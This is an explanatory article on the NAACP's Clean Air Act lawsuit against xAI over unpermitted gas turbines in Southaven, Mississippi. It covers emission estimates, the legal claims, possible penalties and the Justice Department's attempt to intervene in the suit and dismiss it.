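# The Justice Department's intervention for xAI in the NAACP's Clean Air Act lawsuit

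## The lawsuit and the law behind it

*NAACP v. X.AI Corp.* is a federal lawsuit about air pollution from a power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. The plant's gas turbines supply electricity to Colossus 2, a data center just over the state line in Memphis, Tennessee, that powers Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI. While xAI builds a permanent plant on the site, it is running temporary turbines without air permits. On April 14, 2026, the NAACP, a national civil rights organization, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act, the main US federal law on air pollution. The NAACP argues that nobody may build or run such a plant without permits. xAI and Mississippi's regulators say that temporary turbines of this kind do not need them.

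Two months later the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff, alongside the NAACP, and then to use a plaintiff's power to drop the case whether or not the NAACP agreed. It asked for dismissal "with prejudice", which would keep the NAACP from bringing the same claims again. It filed no pollution case of its own against xAI. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that any penalty or shutdown order would conflict with federal policy. It also argues that enforcing federal law is the executive branch's job, so a private group may not continue a case once the executive objects, and that Grok matters to national security because the military uses it. Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case on October 19 but refused to dismiss it.

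The news outlet Word In Black (2026) called the department's move unprecedented. So did the NAACP's lawyers, who have an interest in describing it that way, but the department's own brief partly supports the description. To show that federal enforcement takes priority over private enforcement, its lawyers cited cases in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had itself acted against the pollution. In one, EPA brought the polluter into compliance after the private suit began. In another, it filed a later case and settled it, and the settlement cut off the private claims. In the Southaven case, the government is seeking nothing from xAI. The department's lawyers acknowledged this difference but argued that it strengthened their case. They reasoned that if private plaintiffs may not seek more than EPA obtained, it is even more intrusive for them to seek relief when the government has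 decided to seek none.

### The parties

The NAACP and its Mississippi State Conference are suing on behalf of members who, they say, breathe the pollution. Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, both nonprofit law organizations, represent the plaintiffs.

The defendants are xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech LLC, which owns and operates the turbines. xAI's parent is SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which held the largest initial public offering in history only days before the government's motion. SpaceX has since renamed its AI division SpaceXAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), which cites CNBC. Some coverage therefore refers to the same company as SpaceX, including Ireland's *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (2026).

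The public radio station WPLN noted that Musk gave more to President Trump's campaign than any other donor and led the administration's cost-cutting initiative early in 2025. Laura Thoms, Earthjustice's enforcement director, called the motion a "desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies". Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, whose name heads the motion, said it was meant to protect national security and promote American energy and innovation. The legal question is whether the government has the power to end the case, whatever its motive.

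Although EPA administers the Clean Air Act, the day after the motion it said it was not a party and referred reporters' questions to the Justice Department. The legal commentary site Balls & Strikes pointed out that Congress gave the right to join a private enforcement case to EPA's administrator. In its brief, the department attributed that right to "the United States". Judge Brown later directed EPA to file a pleading, the formal statement of claims that a newcomer to a lawsuit must supply. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reported that the Justice Department mentioned her instruction in a footnote to the complaint it filed on October 23.

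Mississippi has sided with xAI, though it is not a party to the lawsuit. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) decided that the temporary turbines needed no permit. Governor Tate Reeves wrote a letter opposing the suit, and the Justice Department attached it to its motion. Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) quoted Reeves's warning that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy.

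Judge Brown sits in the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. Appeals from that court go to the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals, whose precedents bind her. The government has already gone to the Fifth Circuit once, without success.

### What the Clean Air Act requires

The NAACP's claims draw on a part of the Act under which EPA sets national standards for how much of certain pollutants the outdoor air may contain. Each state then writes a state implementation plan, or SIP, with rules for keeping its air within those standards. The plan needs EPA's approval, and EPA can require changes if the plan proves inadequate. Once EPA has approved the plan, federal courts can enforce it.

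A SIP has to address new sources of pollution before they are built, because it is much easier to put controls on a plant during design than after it is running. It does this through preconstruction permits, which companies must obtain before they build or substantially change a large stationary source. A stationary source is a fixed emitter such as a power plant. Vehicles and other mobile sources come under different rules, and xAI has tried to have its turbines treated under those rules instead. One of the permit programs is called prevention of significant deterioration, or PSD, and Mississippi's SIP includes provisions to carry it out. These provisions also call for monitoring, so that regulators can tell whether a plant complies with its permit.

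A separate program covers hazardous pollutants, meaning those that can be toxic to people. It also requires approval before anyone builds a new major source. EPA has set emission limits for certain stationary combustion turbines, along with monitoring, reporting and record-keeping requirements. The NAACP alleges violations of the state plan, the PSD program and the hazardous-pollutant rules.

States do much of the everyday enforcement, but EPA can also order a company to comply, impose an administrative penalty, or sue for civil penalties and an injunction. Some violations are crimes. EPA can act even when the state does not object. In a 2004 case from Alaska, the Supreme Court held that EPA may block construction of a facility after the state agency has issued a permit for it.

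That last power makes the Justice Department's public position a little awkward. In a statement that WPLN quoted, the department stressed that Mississippi is responsible for the Southaven plant's permits and that the state "decided no permit was required". In court, however, its lawyers quoted an older appeals court decision that gives EPA final authority under the Act. These positions are compatible, since a federal government with final authority may choose to leave a state's decision alone. But then the fact that MDEQ, a state agency, made the decision does not make it final. According to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026), the NAACP's complaint goes further and argues that MDEQ has no authority to exempt a source that the Act itself subjects to permitting.

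### How a citizen suit works

Private parties come third in enforcing the Act, after EPA and the states. They enforce it through citizen suits, which are lawsuits against alleged violators under a provision dating from 1970 (42 U.S.C. § 7604). Nearly every major federal environmental statute has a similar provision, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. The Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act both do, and courts often draw on decisions about one statute's provision when interpreting another's. A power to end the Southaven case would therefore be hard to limit to air pollution cases.

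The Supreme Court wrote in *Gwaltney*, a 1987 Clean Water Act case, that citizen suits exist to "supplement rather than to supplant" government action, a phrase the Justice Department relies on. Earthjustice describes the suits in fairly similar terms, as a backstop for communities when regulators fail to act. The two sides disagree about what counts as failing to act. In the department's view, an agency that has looked at a case and decided against enforcement has done its job.

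Anyone who wants to bring a citizen suit over a breach of an emission standard or limit must notify EPA, the state and the alleged violator 60 days beforehand. Suits over permitting violations fall under a separate clause with no waiting period. The 60 days give the government time to step in. If EPA or the state files its own case and pursues it diligently, the diligent-prosecution bar prevents the private party from starting one. For a complaint filed on April 14, the notice had to go out by the middle of February. Neither EPA nor Mississippi brought a case against xAI in that time, so the bar did not apply.

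A private plaintiff can then file a complaint against a polluter that exceeds emission limits or lacks a permit, or against EPA for neglecting a duty that the Act makes mandatory. The plaintiff must also have standing, which roughly means that the violation harms the plaintiff and a court order could help. Organizations commonly meet this test through their members. xAI argued that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf, but Judge Brown rejected xAI's objections to the suit on October 30.

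On filing, the plaintiff must send a copy of the complaint to the US attorney general and to EPA. The government may then intervene "as a matter of right at any time", which is how the Justice Department joined this case. A judge cannot keep it out, however late it intervenes or whatever it plans to argue. In a 2000 decision, the Supreme Court noted that the executive branch can intervene in a citizen suit it opposes to put its views before the court. The main dispute in this case is whether the government can do more than state its views. In the order allowing the intervention, Judge Brown wrote that what the United States can do after intervening "is another matter", as quoted in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

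The government must also have a chance to review any settlement between the private plaintiff and the polluter before the court may approve it.

A plaintiff who wins can obtain civil penalties, an injunction requiring the violator to comply, or both, and the NAACP has asked for both. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, the NAACP wants the court to declare that xAI broke the law, stop the unpermitted turbines and order the best available pollution controls. It also seeks penalties of up to $124,426 for each day of violation. The NAACP dates the first turbines to August 1, 2025, and a single violation that ran from then until the day of the complaint would cost about $32 million at the maximum rate. That is a small sum for a company whose parent is worth more than $2 trillion, and the threat to the power supply probably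 worries xAI more.

Apart from a limited exception, the penalties go to the US Treasury. Neither the NAACP nor the people who live near the plant would receive them, and the Act offers no damages for past harm. Much of the constitutional argument depends on this arrangement. The Justice Department says that a private group that collects fines for the Treasury is exercising the government's power to punish, and cannot do so against the government's wishes. The usual reply is that a fine helps the neighbors by deterring further pollution, whoever receives the money. The Supreme Court accepted that reasoning on standing in its 2000 decision, and the department has reserved the right to argue on appeal that the Court was wrong.

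### Timeline

The main events up to the end of October 2026 were these:

- February 2026: The NAACP gives notice that it intends to sue.
- March: MDEQ approves air permits for the permanent turbines that xAI plans for the site. The temporary ones remain without permits.
- April 14: The NAACP and its Mississippi conference file their complaint.
- May 6: They ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would shut the turbines down before trial.
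- May 13: The court holds a status conference. The Justice Department has just disclosed that it may step in, and the court sets a deadline of June 15 for its motion and for xAI's.
- June 15: The Justice Department moves to intervene and dismiss. xAI files its own motion to dismiss the same day.
- October 19: Judge Brown allows the intervention and refuses the dismissal. Shortly before, the Fifth Circuit had turned down the government's request to halt proceedings, because she had not yet ruled.
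- October 23: The government files a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the suit cannot proceed over its objection.
- October 30: Judge Brown denies xAI's motion to dismiss, without deciding whether xAI broke the law.

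## The Southaven turbines and the NAACP's complaint

### Why xAI built its own power plant

xAI trains Grok at Colossus 2, and the local grid could not supply the data center with enough electricity on the company's schedule. Gaffney (2026), in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, reported that xAI brought in portable gas turbines instead of waiting for a utility upgrade or a conventional power plant. The site is about a mile from the data center.

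Waiting would probably have cost a great deal. Gaffney cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the first 27 turbines, with a capacity of 495 megawatts, would support $5 billion to $6 billion of revenue a year. This is an industry-wide estimate of revenue before costs, and Grok may earn much less.

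xAI had used the same method before. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), an xAI subsidiary had installed 35 turbines at Colossus 1, the company's first Memphis data center, by the end of March 2025. It had no air permits when it began running them, and later obtained a permit for a different set. At a public meeting, xAI's vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, said the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done there.

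MZX Tech acquired the Southaven land in July 2025. On July 25, Mayo told MDEQ about the plan, and four days later the agency agreed that trailer-mounted turbines staying less than 12 months needed no permit. The first three turbines were on site by August 1. xAI was already planning permanent gas generation at the same address, according to the Daily Memphian's *Plans for Southaven xAI site could mean more air emissions for Memphis* (2025).

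### How the plant grew

xAI's consultants reported the temporary plant's progress to MDEQ by email and announced its eighteenth turbine on September 10, 2025. Aerial photographs taken on October 31 confirmed the count of 18. The consultants announced nine more in December, and MDEQ counted 27 as of December 18, according to News From The States. The NAACP named these 27 turbines when it sued.

That number was out of date by the day of the filing. A satellite photograph taken on April 14, 2026 showed six more turbines, all of which had arrived since March 3. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on May 6, put the total at 33, which was also too low by then. Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* reported that, according to MDEQ, xAI had added 19 turbines between March 25 and May 2, which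 brought the total to 46.

In June, Mississippi Today reported a count of 57 turbines, based on court filings. On July 14, Reuters reported 59, based on correspondence between regulators and xAI's representatives. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, compared that count with the 27 that xAI had acknowledged in January.

The latest and highest count is 69 turbines, from an order MDEQ announced on July 30, 2026. Gaffney put the plant's capacity at about 1,775 megawatts by July, more than three times its December capacity. MDEQ had told reporters in May that xAI did not have to notify it about additional temporary turbines. When asked whether there was a limit on their number, the agency said it was "evaluating the situation", according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026).

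In the July order, xAI agreed to begin retiring the turbines on August 18. Most must stop by April 2027, and the last by July 14, 2027. MDEQ is letting 13 turbines run past its original 12-month limit, three of them by as much as five months. xAI had asked for the extra time because supply problems were delaying the permanent turbines.

### The permit for 41 permanent turbines

MZX Tech applied for the permanent plant's air permit in August 2025, after the temporary turbines had begun to arrive, and revised the application in January. *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026) reported that Mississippi regulators approved it on March 10, 2026, a week after the project was discussed at the White House. The NAACP quotes emails between EPA and MDEQ employees about a "rush to get this permit finalized" and a "directive from my upper management" to move quickly, but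 the quoted passages do not explain the hurry.

The permit covers 41 turbines with a total capacity of 1,200 megawatts and limits their nitrogen oxide emissions to 423.39 tons a year. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that, according to xAI's application, the plant would still emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases and 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants a year.

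The NAACP and another group, Young, Gifted and Green, appealed the permit. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reported that the state's Permit Board upheld it after a hearing on November 9 and 10. That decision does not resolve the federal lawsuit, because the permit covers different makes and models from the temporary turbines. Mississippi's rules also keep a company liable for anything it built or ran unlawfully before obtaining a permit.

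### What the turbines could emit

The pollution totals in the case are mostly estimates of potential emissions, roughly the most a plant could release if it ran at full capacity all year. Actual emissions depend on how many turbines run, for how long, and how well their pollution controls work. When a photographer took thermal images of the plant on October 31, 2025, at least nine of the 18 turbines were running.

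The estimates also depend on the number of turbines assumed. An engineer working for the NAACP calculated the totals for 27 and 33 turbines. WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA’s largest coal plant for climate pollution* gives two estimates of nitrogen oxides for 59 turbines. The lower one comes from xAI's own emission data, and the higher one comes from an analyst at the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, who identified the turbine models from aerial images.

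Potential emissions in tons a year:

| Turbines | Nitrogen oxides | Carbon monoxide | Fine particles | Formaldehyde | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1,733 | 588 | 182 | about 19 | NAACP |
| 33 | 2,508 | 837 | 236 | no estimate | NAACP |
| 59 | 4,400 to 5,300 | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | WPLN |

Higher figures circulated after the October rulings. In November, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* put the plant's emissions at over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. The plant's growth is enough to explain both figures. The nitrogen oxides figure falls within WPLN's range for 59 turbines. Scaling the NAACP's 19 tons of formaldehyde up to 59 turbines gives about 42 tons by turbine count or 54 by generating capacity. The later figures should therefore not be attributed to the 27 turbines in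 the complaint. They are also best read as potential emissions, although the headline presents them as what the plant allegedly emits.

The same caution applies to rankings. The NAACP calls the plant by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area, and says the next largest emitted 743 tons in the most recent reporting year. This ranking compares the plant's potential emissions with the runner-up's reported emissions. The 27 turbines would have had to emit about 43 percent of their potential to match the runner-up. That seems likely for machines that power a data center around the clock, but nobody has confirmed it by measurement. WPLN makes a similar comparison with Tennessee's Cumberland coal plant, which emits 3,921 tons a year. Based on xAI's data, the turbines would need to emit about 89 percent of their potential to match that plant.

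#### Pollution controls

xAI says that it does control the pollution. In November 2025 its consultants told MDEQ that all of the smaller turbines, a model called the SMT-130, were running with two kinds of equipment. One is selective catalytic reduction, which uses a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The other is an oxidation catalyst, which reduces carbon monoxide and formaldehyde. The larger turbines used water injection, which cools the flame so that less nitrogen oxide forms.

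The NAACP accepts that 14 turbines have selective catalytic reduction. It objects that the larger ones do not, and says that adding it could cut their nitrogen oxide emissions by 90 percent or more. By the NAACP's count, 13 of the original 27 turbines lacked the equipment, as did all six that arrived in March and April. Those six raised the plant's potential nitrogen oxide emissions by 45 percent.

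The permanent plant's permit allows about 0.35 tons of nitrogen oxides a year per megawatt of capacity. The NAACP's estimate for the 27 temporary turbines works out to 3.5 tons per megawatt, ten times as much, which suggests how far pollution controls can cut emissions.

In July 2026, xAI said that it was investing in new emission control technology for the mobile turbines. If it installs that equipment, the estimates for 59 turbines may be too high. But xAI has no permit requiring it to keep the controls running, and the NAACP therefore argues that voluntary controls are no substitute for enforceable ones.

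### Air quality and the neighbors

Nitrogen oxides irritate the airways, and long exposure may contribute to asthma. They also react with other chemicals in the air to form ozone and fine particles. Ozone, the main ingredient of smog, can trigger asthma attacks. The particles travel deep into the lungs and bloodstream and raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which says no level of exposure is safe. Carbon monoxide reduces the oxygen that the blood carries to the heart and brain. Formaldehyde irritates the eyes and airways and can cause cancer.

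The nearest homes are half a mile from the plant and the nearest elementary school is a mile away, according to Earthjustice. The NAACP counts nine schools and at least ten church congregations within three miles. About 39 percent of Southaven's residents are Black, as are more than half of neighboring Horn Lake's. On the Tennessee side, about 94 percent of residents within five miles of the site are Black, according to Stanciuc.

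The area already had a smog problem. Several years of readings from air monitors in Memphis and in DeSoto County, where Southaven is located, show ozone above the federal standard. The American Lung Association gave the county an F for ozone in its 2024 and 2026 reports. In 2026 it also gave the county a failing grade for particle pollution, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*. Memphis ranked second in the country for asthma-related emergency room visits in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The US government is defending xAI’s polluting turbines*. Much of this evidence predates the turbines, which first arrived in August 2025, and it cannot be used to measure how much worse xAI has made the air.

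However, EPA classifies DeSoto County as meeting the federal standards, or being in "attainment", as the NAACP acknowledges in its complaint. In a press statement, the NAACP (2026) described greater Memphis as "already failing to meet national smog standards", which fits the monitor readings but not the county's official status. EPA's classification determines which permit program applies. PSD is for areas in attainment, while areas that officially miss the standards have a separate program.

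In May 2026, Gizmodo's *xAI Got Sued Over Its Gas Turbines, so It Naturally Added More* reported that nobody was monitoring emissions from the 46 turbines then on site, because the state treated them as exempt.

The NAACP relies instead on a computer model that MZX Tech submitted for the permanent plant, which projected that pollution would exceed "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers from the stacks. The NAACP reasons that the temporary turbines, which could emit about four times as much nitrogen oxides, must also affect people at that distance. This is decent evidence that the pollution reaches its members, the farthest of whom live about five and a half miles (nine kilometers) away, but weaker evidence of how much it harms them. Significant impact levels are screening thresholds regulators use in permit reviews, and a plant can exceed them without pushing the air past a health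 standard.

The members mostly describe risk and changes in their daily lives. One couple spends less time in their garden and invites family over less often. A nurse who rented a home less than a mile from the plant wore earplugs at night and had moved away by May. Several members have conditions that polluted air can aggravate, but the NAACP does not attribute a specific diagnosis to the turbines. Residents have brought a separate class action over the noise, which Gaffney compares to a plane that takes off and never leaves. The NAACP's Clean Air Act claims do not depend on the noise.

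### The three claims

All three of the NAACP's claims depend on the turbines being stationary sources, which xAI disputes. The claims differ in how much they rely on the emission estimates.

#### Building and running a source without a state permit

Mississippi's SIP requires a preconstruction permit for small stationary sources as well as large ones. Before starting up a new source, a company must also certify that it has finished construction, and it must later apply for an operating permit. The NAACP alleges that xAI and MZX Tech took none of these steps for the 27 turbines.

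The rule has fifteen categories of exemption, including mobile sources, recreational heaters, and equipment for preparing food for retail sale. The NAACP says that temporary sources are not on the list. For this claim, the NAACP doesn't have to prove that the turbines emit a particular amount of pollution. If they are stationary and no exemption covers them, it only has to show that they emit regulated pollutants and that the companies built or ran them without the permits.

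#### Building a major source without a PSD permit

The PSD program covers a plant of this kind if it has the potential to emit at least 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The NAACP estimated that the 27 turbines could emit almost seven times that amount of nitrogen oxides and more than twice that amount of carbon monoxide. Because the law counts potential emissions, xAI could not defeat the claim merely by showing that the turbines ran only part of the time. It would need to show an enforceable limit on their use.

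To get a PSD permit, a company must show by computer modeling that its plant will not cause or contribute to a breach of the air quality standards. The permit must also set emission limits that reflect the "best available control technology". Regulators choose these limits case by case, aiming for the greatest reduction achievable after accounting for costs and energy needs. The NAACP alleges that the companies skipped this process for all 27 turbines, including those that have controls.

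Mississippi also requires a new major source to obtain offsets if the air in its area is worse than the standards allow, whatever the area's official status. Offsets are reductions in pollution elsewhere that make up for the source's own emissions. The NAACP says it knows of no offsets for the Southaven plant.

#### Breaking the rules on hazardous pollutants

The third claim concerns formaldehyde. A plant counts as a major source of hazardous pollutants if it could emit 10 tons a year of any one of them, or 25 tons combined. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. This leaves much less room for error than its nitrogen oxides estimate, since the plant would fall below the 10-ton threshold if its true potential were about half what the NAACP calculated. The later estimate for the larger plant, 47 tons, is well above the threshold.

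EPA's turbine rules for major sources limit formaldehyde emissions and require emission tests at start-up and periodically afterward. The NAACP alleges that xAI and MZX Tech did not meet the limit or do the required testing, monitoring and reporting. If the allegation is true, the companies' failure to test is one reason the public has estimates of the emissions instead of measurements.

### Remedies and penalties

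The NAACP wants an order shutting down the whole plant, "including" the 27 turbines, so the order could also cover turbines that arrived later. It would be nominally permanent, but xAI could run the turbines again once it had permits and met the other requirements.

The NAACP asks for a declaration, pollution controls, penalties, further steps to remedy or offset the harm to public health and the environment, and its legal costs. If xAI removes every temporary turbine by July 2027, orders about how to run them may no longer have any practical effect. But the request for penalties also covers the time the turbines have already run.

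At the maximum daily rate, the ceiling for one violation that continued for the 256 days from August 1, 2025 to the filing of the complaint is:

256 days × $124,426 = $31,853,056, or about $31.9 million.

Each violation can carry its own daily penalty. If the court found one violation under each of the three claims, and all three lasted the full 256 days, the maximum penalty would rise to about $95.6 million. The NAACP says only that the plant began operating "on or before October 2025", so violations that depend on operation may have started later than those that depend on construction. The court might also count more than three violations, because the first claim alone involves several missing approvals. If a single violation dating from August 2025 continued until December 5, 2026, it would have lasted 491 days, and its maximum penalty would be about $61.1 million.

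A court may award far less than any of these amounts, because the Act sets a maximum penalty but no minimum. It directs judges to consider the size of the business, its compliance history and good faith, the length and seriousness of the violation, and what the company gained by not complying. Several federal appeals courts have also held that the violation of building without a permit ends when construction does, which could reduce the number of days penalized for that part of the case.

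These factors are mixed for xAI. The company asked the state before installing the turbines, and the state agreed in a letter that they were exempt, which is fairly good evidence of good faith even if the state was wrong. But xAI may have gained a great deal by not waiting for a permit. At Cleanview's rate, the first 27 turbines would support roughly $14 million to $16 million of revenue a day, so xAI could cover the $31.9 million ceiling with about two days' revenue.

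## Whether the right to intervene includes a right to dismiss

The Clean Air Act does not mention a government power to dismiss a citizen suit. To find one, the Justice Department combined the Act's intervention clause with the federal rules of procedure and case law about parties who join a lawsuit late. The memorandum that the U.S. Department of Justice filed with its June 15 motion reasons as follows:

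1. The Act allows the government to intervene in a citizen suit as of right (42 U.S.C. § 7604(c)(2)).
2. Anyone who intervenes as of right has the status of an original party.
3. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 41(a)(1)(A)(i), a plaintiff may dismiss an action until the defendant serves an answer or a motion for summary judgment, which is a request to win without a trial.
4. xAI had served neither, so the government could join as a plaintiff and dismiss the action at once.

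The Justice Department had to join as a plaintiff because a defendant cannot drop a case. It wanted the same result as xAI, and *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026) described it as joining the lawsuit "with SpaceXAI", but it was formally asking to become a co-plaintiff with the NAACP.

The plan also depended on how xAI responded to the complaint. On June 15 the company filed a motion to dismiss, which does not count as an answer. If it had filed an answer, the government could have dropped the case only with every party's consent or the judge's permission.

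A dismissal under Rule 41 does not require a court order at this early stage, so the department concluded that Judge Brown had no real decision to make. It listed its reasons for opposing the suit, including the military's use of Grok, but told her that they did not determine whether she should dismiss. It cited *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that treated an agency's refusal to enforce the law as generally unsuitable for judicial review. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, though an opponent, fairly described what the memorandum asked for as a "unilateral and unreviewable veto power over citizen suits".

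### Who holds the right to intervene

The intervention clause names EPA's administrator, while the department's memorandum refers to "the United States." *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reported the NAACP's objection that the right did not belong to the Justice Department or to the administration as a whole. EPA's statement that it was not a party, reported in ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*, helped the NAACP's argument.

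On July 7, the department filed a corrected motion with the backing of EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin. It also opposed the NAACP's request to strike the intervention bid. MLex's *US defends right to intervene in NAACP's xAI air pollution lawsuit* (2026) quoted the department's argument that the request "falls woefully short of the high bar for striking filings".

The correction appears to have solved the problem. Justice Department lawyers normally represent EPA in court, so the original motion lacked only a decision by the official who holds the right to intervene. Judge Brown ruled in October that the administrator may intervene, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Zeldin's support probably also strengthened the department's argument a little, because that argument relies on EPA's role under the Act and EPA had not taken a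 position in court as of June 15.

### Dropping another plaintiff's claims

A right to dismiss a case is much harder to establish than a right to join it. When two people sue the same defendant and one withdraws, the other can usually continue. The Supreme Court applied a similar principle to settlements in *Firefighters v. City of Cleveland* (1986), holding that an intervenor may present its objections to the court but cannot block a settlement between other parties merely by withholding consent. The Court also said that parties who settle cannot dispose of the claims of anyone who has not agreed.

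The department relied on two Fifth Circuit decisions, from 1978 and 1983, to argue that an intervenor as of right becomes an original party and may litigate the case fully. But the NAACP is an original party too. Equal status would let the government file briefs, call witnesses and appeal, as the NAACP can. It would also let the government drop its own claims, but the government had none in June because it had not filed a pleading.

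If party status were enough to allow dismissal, private intervenors could also dismiss EPA's own cases. When EPA sues a polluter in federal court over an emission standard, the Act lets any person intervene as a matter of right. A factory's neighbor who did so would become an original party and could then dismiss the case before the factory answered, a result nobody in the Southaven case argues for.

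The department responds that the government's position is special. It argues that Congress let the government intervene in citizen suits to protect federal policy from private plaintiffs with other interests, and that a right given for that purpose must include the power to dismiss. The argument therefore depends less on Rule 41 than on how much control EPA has as the Act's main enforcer.

### Primary enforcement and *Gwaltney*

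Both sides accept that citizen suits supplement government enforcement, but they disagree about whether the government may stop a citizen suit when it has taken no enforcement action of its own.

The department's main authority is *Gwaltney*, the 1987 Clean Water Act case. The Chesapeake Bay Foundation and another environmental group had sued a Virginia meatpacker for repeatedly exceeding the limits in its water pollution permit. The company said the violations had stopped before the suit began, and the Supreme Court held that the statute did not allow citizen suits over violations wholly in the past.

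The Court gave the example of EPA ordering a polluter to comply and agreeing not to seek penalties. If private plaintiffs could later sue for the penalties EPA "chose to forgo", the Court reasoned, they would considerably curtail EPA's discretion and intrude on the government's role rather than fill gaps in it.

The department relied on this example but left out part of it. In the Court's example, EPA gives up the penalties on condition that the polluter take some extreme corrective action, such as installing expensive machinery that the law does not otherwise require. A later private suit would upset a bargain that had led to cleaner water. The department cited no such bargain with xAI. The company did agree to retire its temporary turbines, but it made that agreement with MDEQ, six weeks after the department filed its motion.

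The main lower-court decisions in the memorandum have the same limitation, because EPA had acted against the pollution in each case. They include *Environmental Conservation Organization v. City of Dallas* (2008), a Fifth Circuit decision that binds Judge Brown, and *Ellis v. Gallatin Steel* (2004), in which the private plaintiffs wanted stricter terms than EPA had obtained.

The department took its warning that citizens may not "commandeer the federal enforcement machinery" from *Dubois v. Thomas* (1987). That case was an attempt to make EPA itself enforce the law, whereas the NAACP is not asking EPA to do anything.

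The department's most direct support comes from a 2024 dissent in a case against ExxonMobil, where Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit wrote in a footnote that the Act "authorizes citizen suits only with the consent of governing authorities". The dissent does not bind Judge Brown, but seven other judges joined it, and the Fifth Circuit hears appeals from her rulings.

The NAACP argued in its July opposition that no court had held that the government has this power, according to Greenberg Traurig. In the NAACP's first response to the motion, Thoms said that courts across the nation had upheld the right to bring citizen suits. Both points are limited evidence, because courts had little opportunity to decide the question. The government had never before intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant and argued that the court must dismiss it, according to the Harvard Environmental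 & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*. That history is perhaps better evidence for the NAACP. Private plaintiffs have brought thousands of environmental suits over several decades, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, and past administrations must have disliked some of them.

#### The notice rules

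The department also argued that the Act's rules on notice and settlement review would become ineffective if the government could not end a suit that conflicted with its policies.

But these rules are useful even without a power to dismiss, because they give the government information and a chance to speak before the court acts. The Act also provides that a judgment in a citizen suit does not bind the United States if it was not a party, so a private plaintiff's loss does not limit the government's later enforcement.

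Even the passages the department quoted describe the government trying to persuade a judge. One is a 1985 statement in Congress that notice of a complaint lets the government "point out to a court" where a ruling would conflict with its enforcement program. The other is the Supreme Court's remark in 2000 that the executive branch can bring its views to a court's attention.

A 1970 Senate report on the Act supports the department somewhat better. The senators anticipated that a private plaintiff might sue when the agency had not begun its own proceedings, and that the court might dismiss the case in light of what the agency had done. But they expected judges to "consider" the suit with the agency's action in mind, a role the department was telling Judge Brown she did not have.

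#### Failing to enforce and choosing not to

In *Gwaltney*, the Supreme Court said that citizen suits are proper only if government agencies "fail" to exercise their enforcement responsibility. The department maintains that a considered refusal is not a failure. On that reading, a private plaintiff could sue when an agency was careless or slow, but not when it had deliberately decided not to act against a polluter. That would bar some of the suits neighbors most need. Because the department also says that courts may not examine its reasons, the government could defeat any suit by stating that it had considered the matter.

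Greenberg Traurig's lawyers also said that enforcement discretion ordinarily means deciding how to respond when someone breaks a rule. In the Southaven case, neither EPA nor the state required xAI to get a permit in the first place. The lawyers considered treating that earlier decision as one the courts cannot review to be a much broader use of enforcement discretion.

They also saw a problem for the government if it claims EPA has decided that the turbines need no permit. An informal EPA opinion might not block a citizen suit, and although a definitive ruling might, opponents could then challenge it in court. The memorandum mostly avoids this problem by attributing the permit decision to Mississippi and basing the federal objection on policy. The drawback is that the department has not given a court any federal finding that xAI complied with the law.

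### Why Congress wrote a diligent-prosecution bar

Congress gave the government a way to block citizen suits, called the diligent-prosecution bar, but it applies only if EPA or the state has filed its own case and is pursuing it diligently. Even then, the private party may join the government's case as of right if it is in federal court.

If EPA could end a private suit simply by objecting, it would seldom need to meet these conditions, and the diligence requirement would have very little effect on it. EPA could file a weak case and neglect it, or file no case at all, and still end the private suit.

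The bar's wording covers suits over emission standards and limits, but not suits under the Act's separate clause on building a major source without a permit, which fits the NAACP's PSD claim. On the department's reading, EPA could therefore end such a claim by objecting to it, even though it could not have used the bar to block the claim by filing its own suit against xAI.

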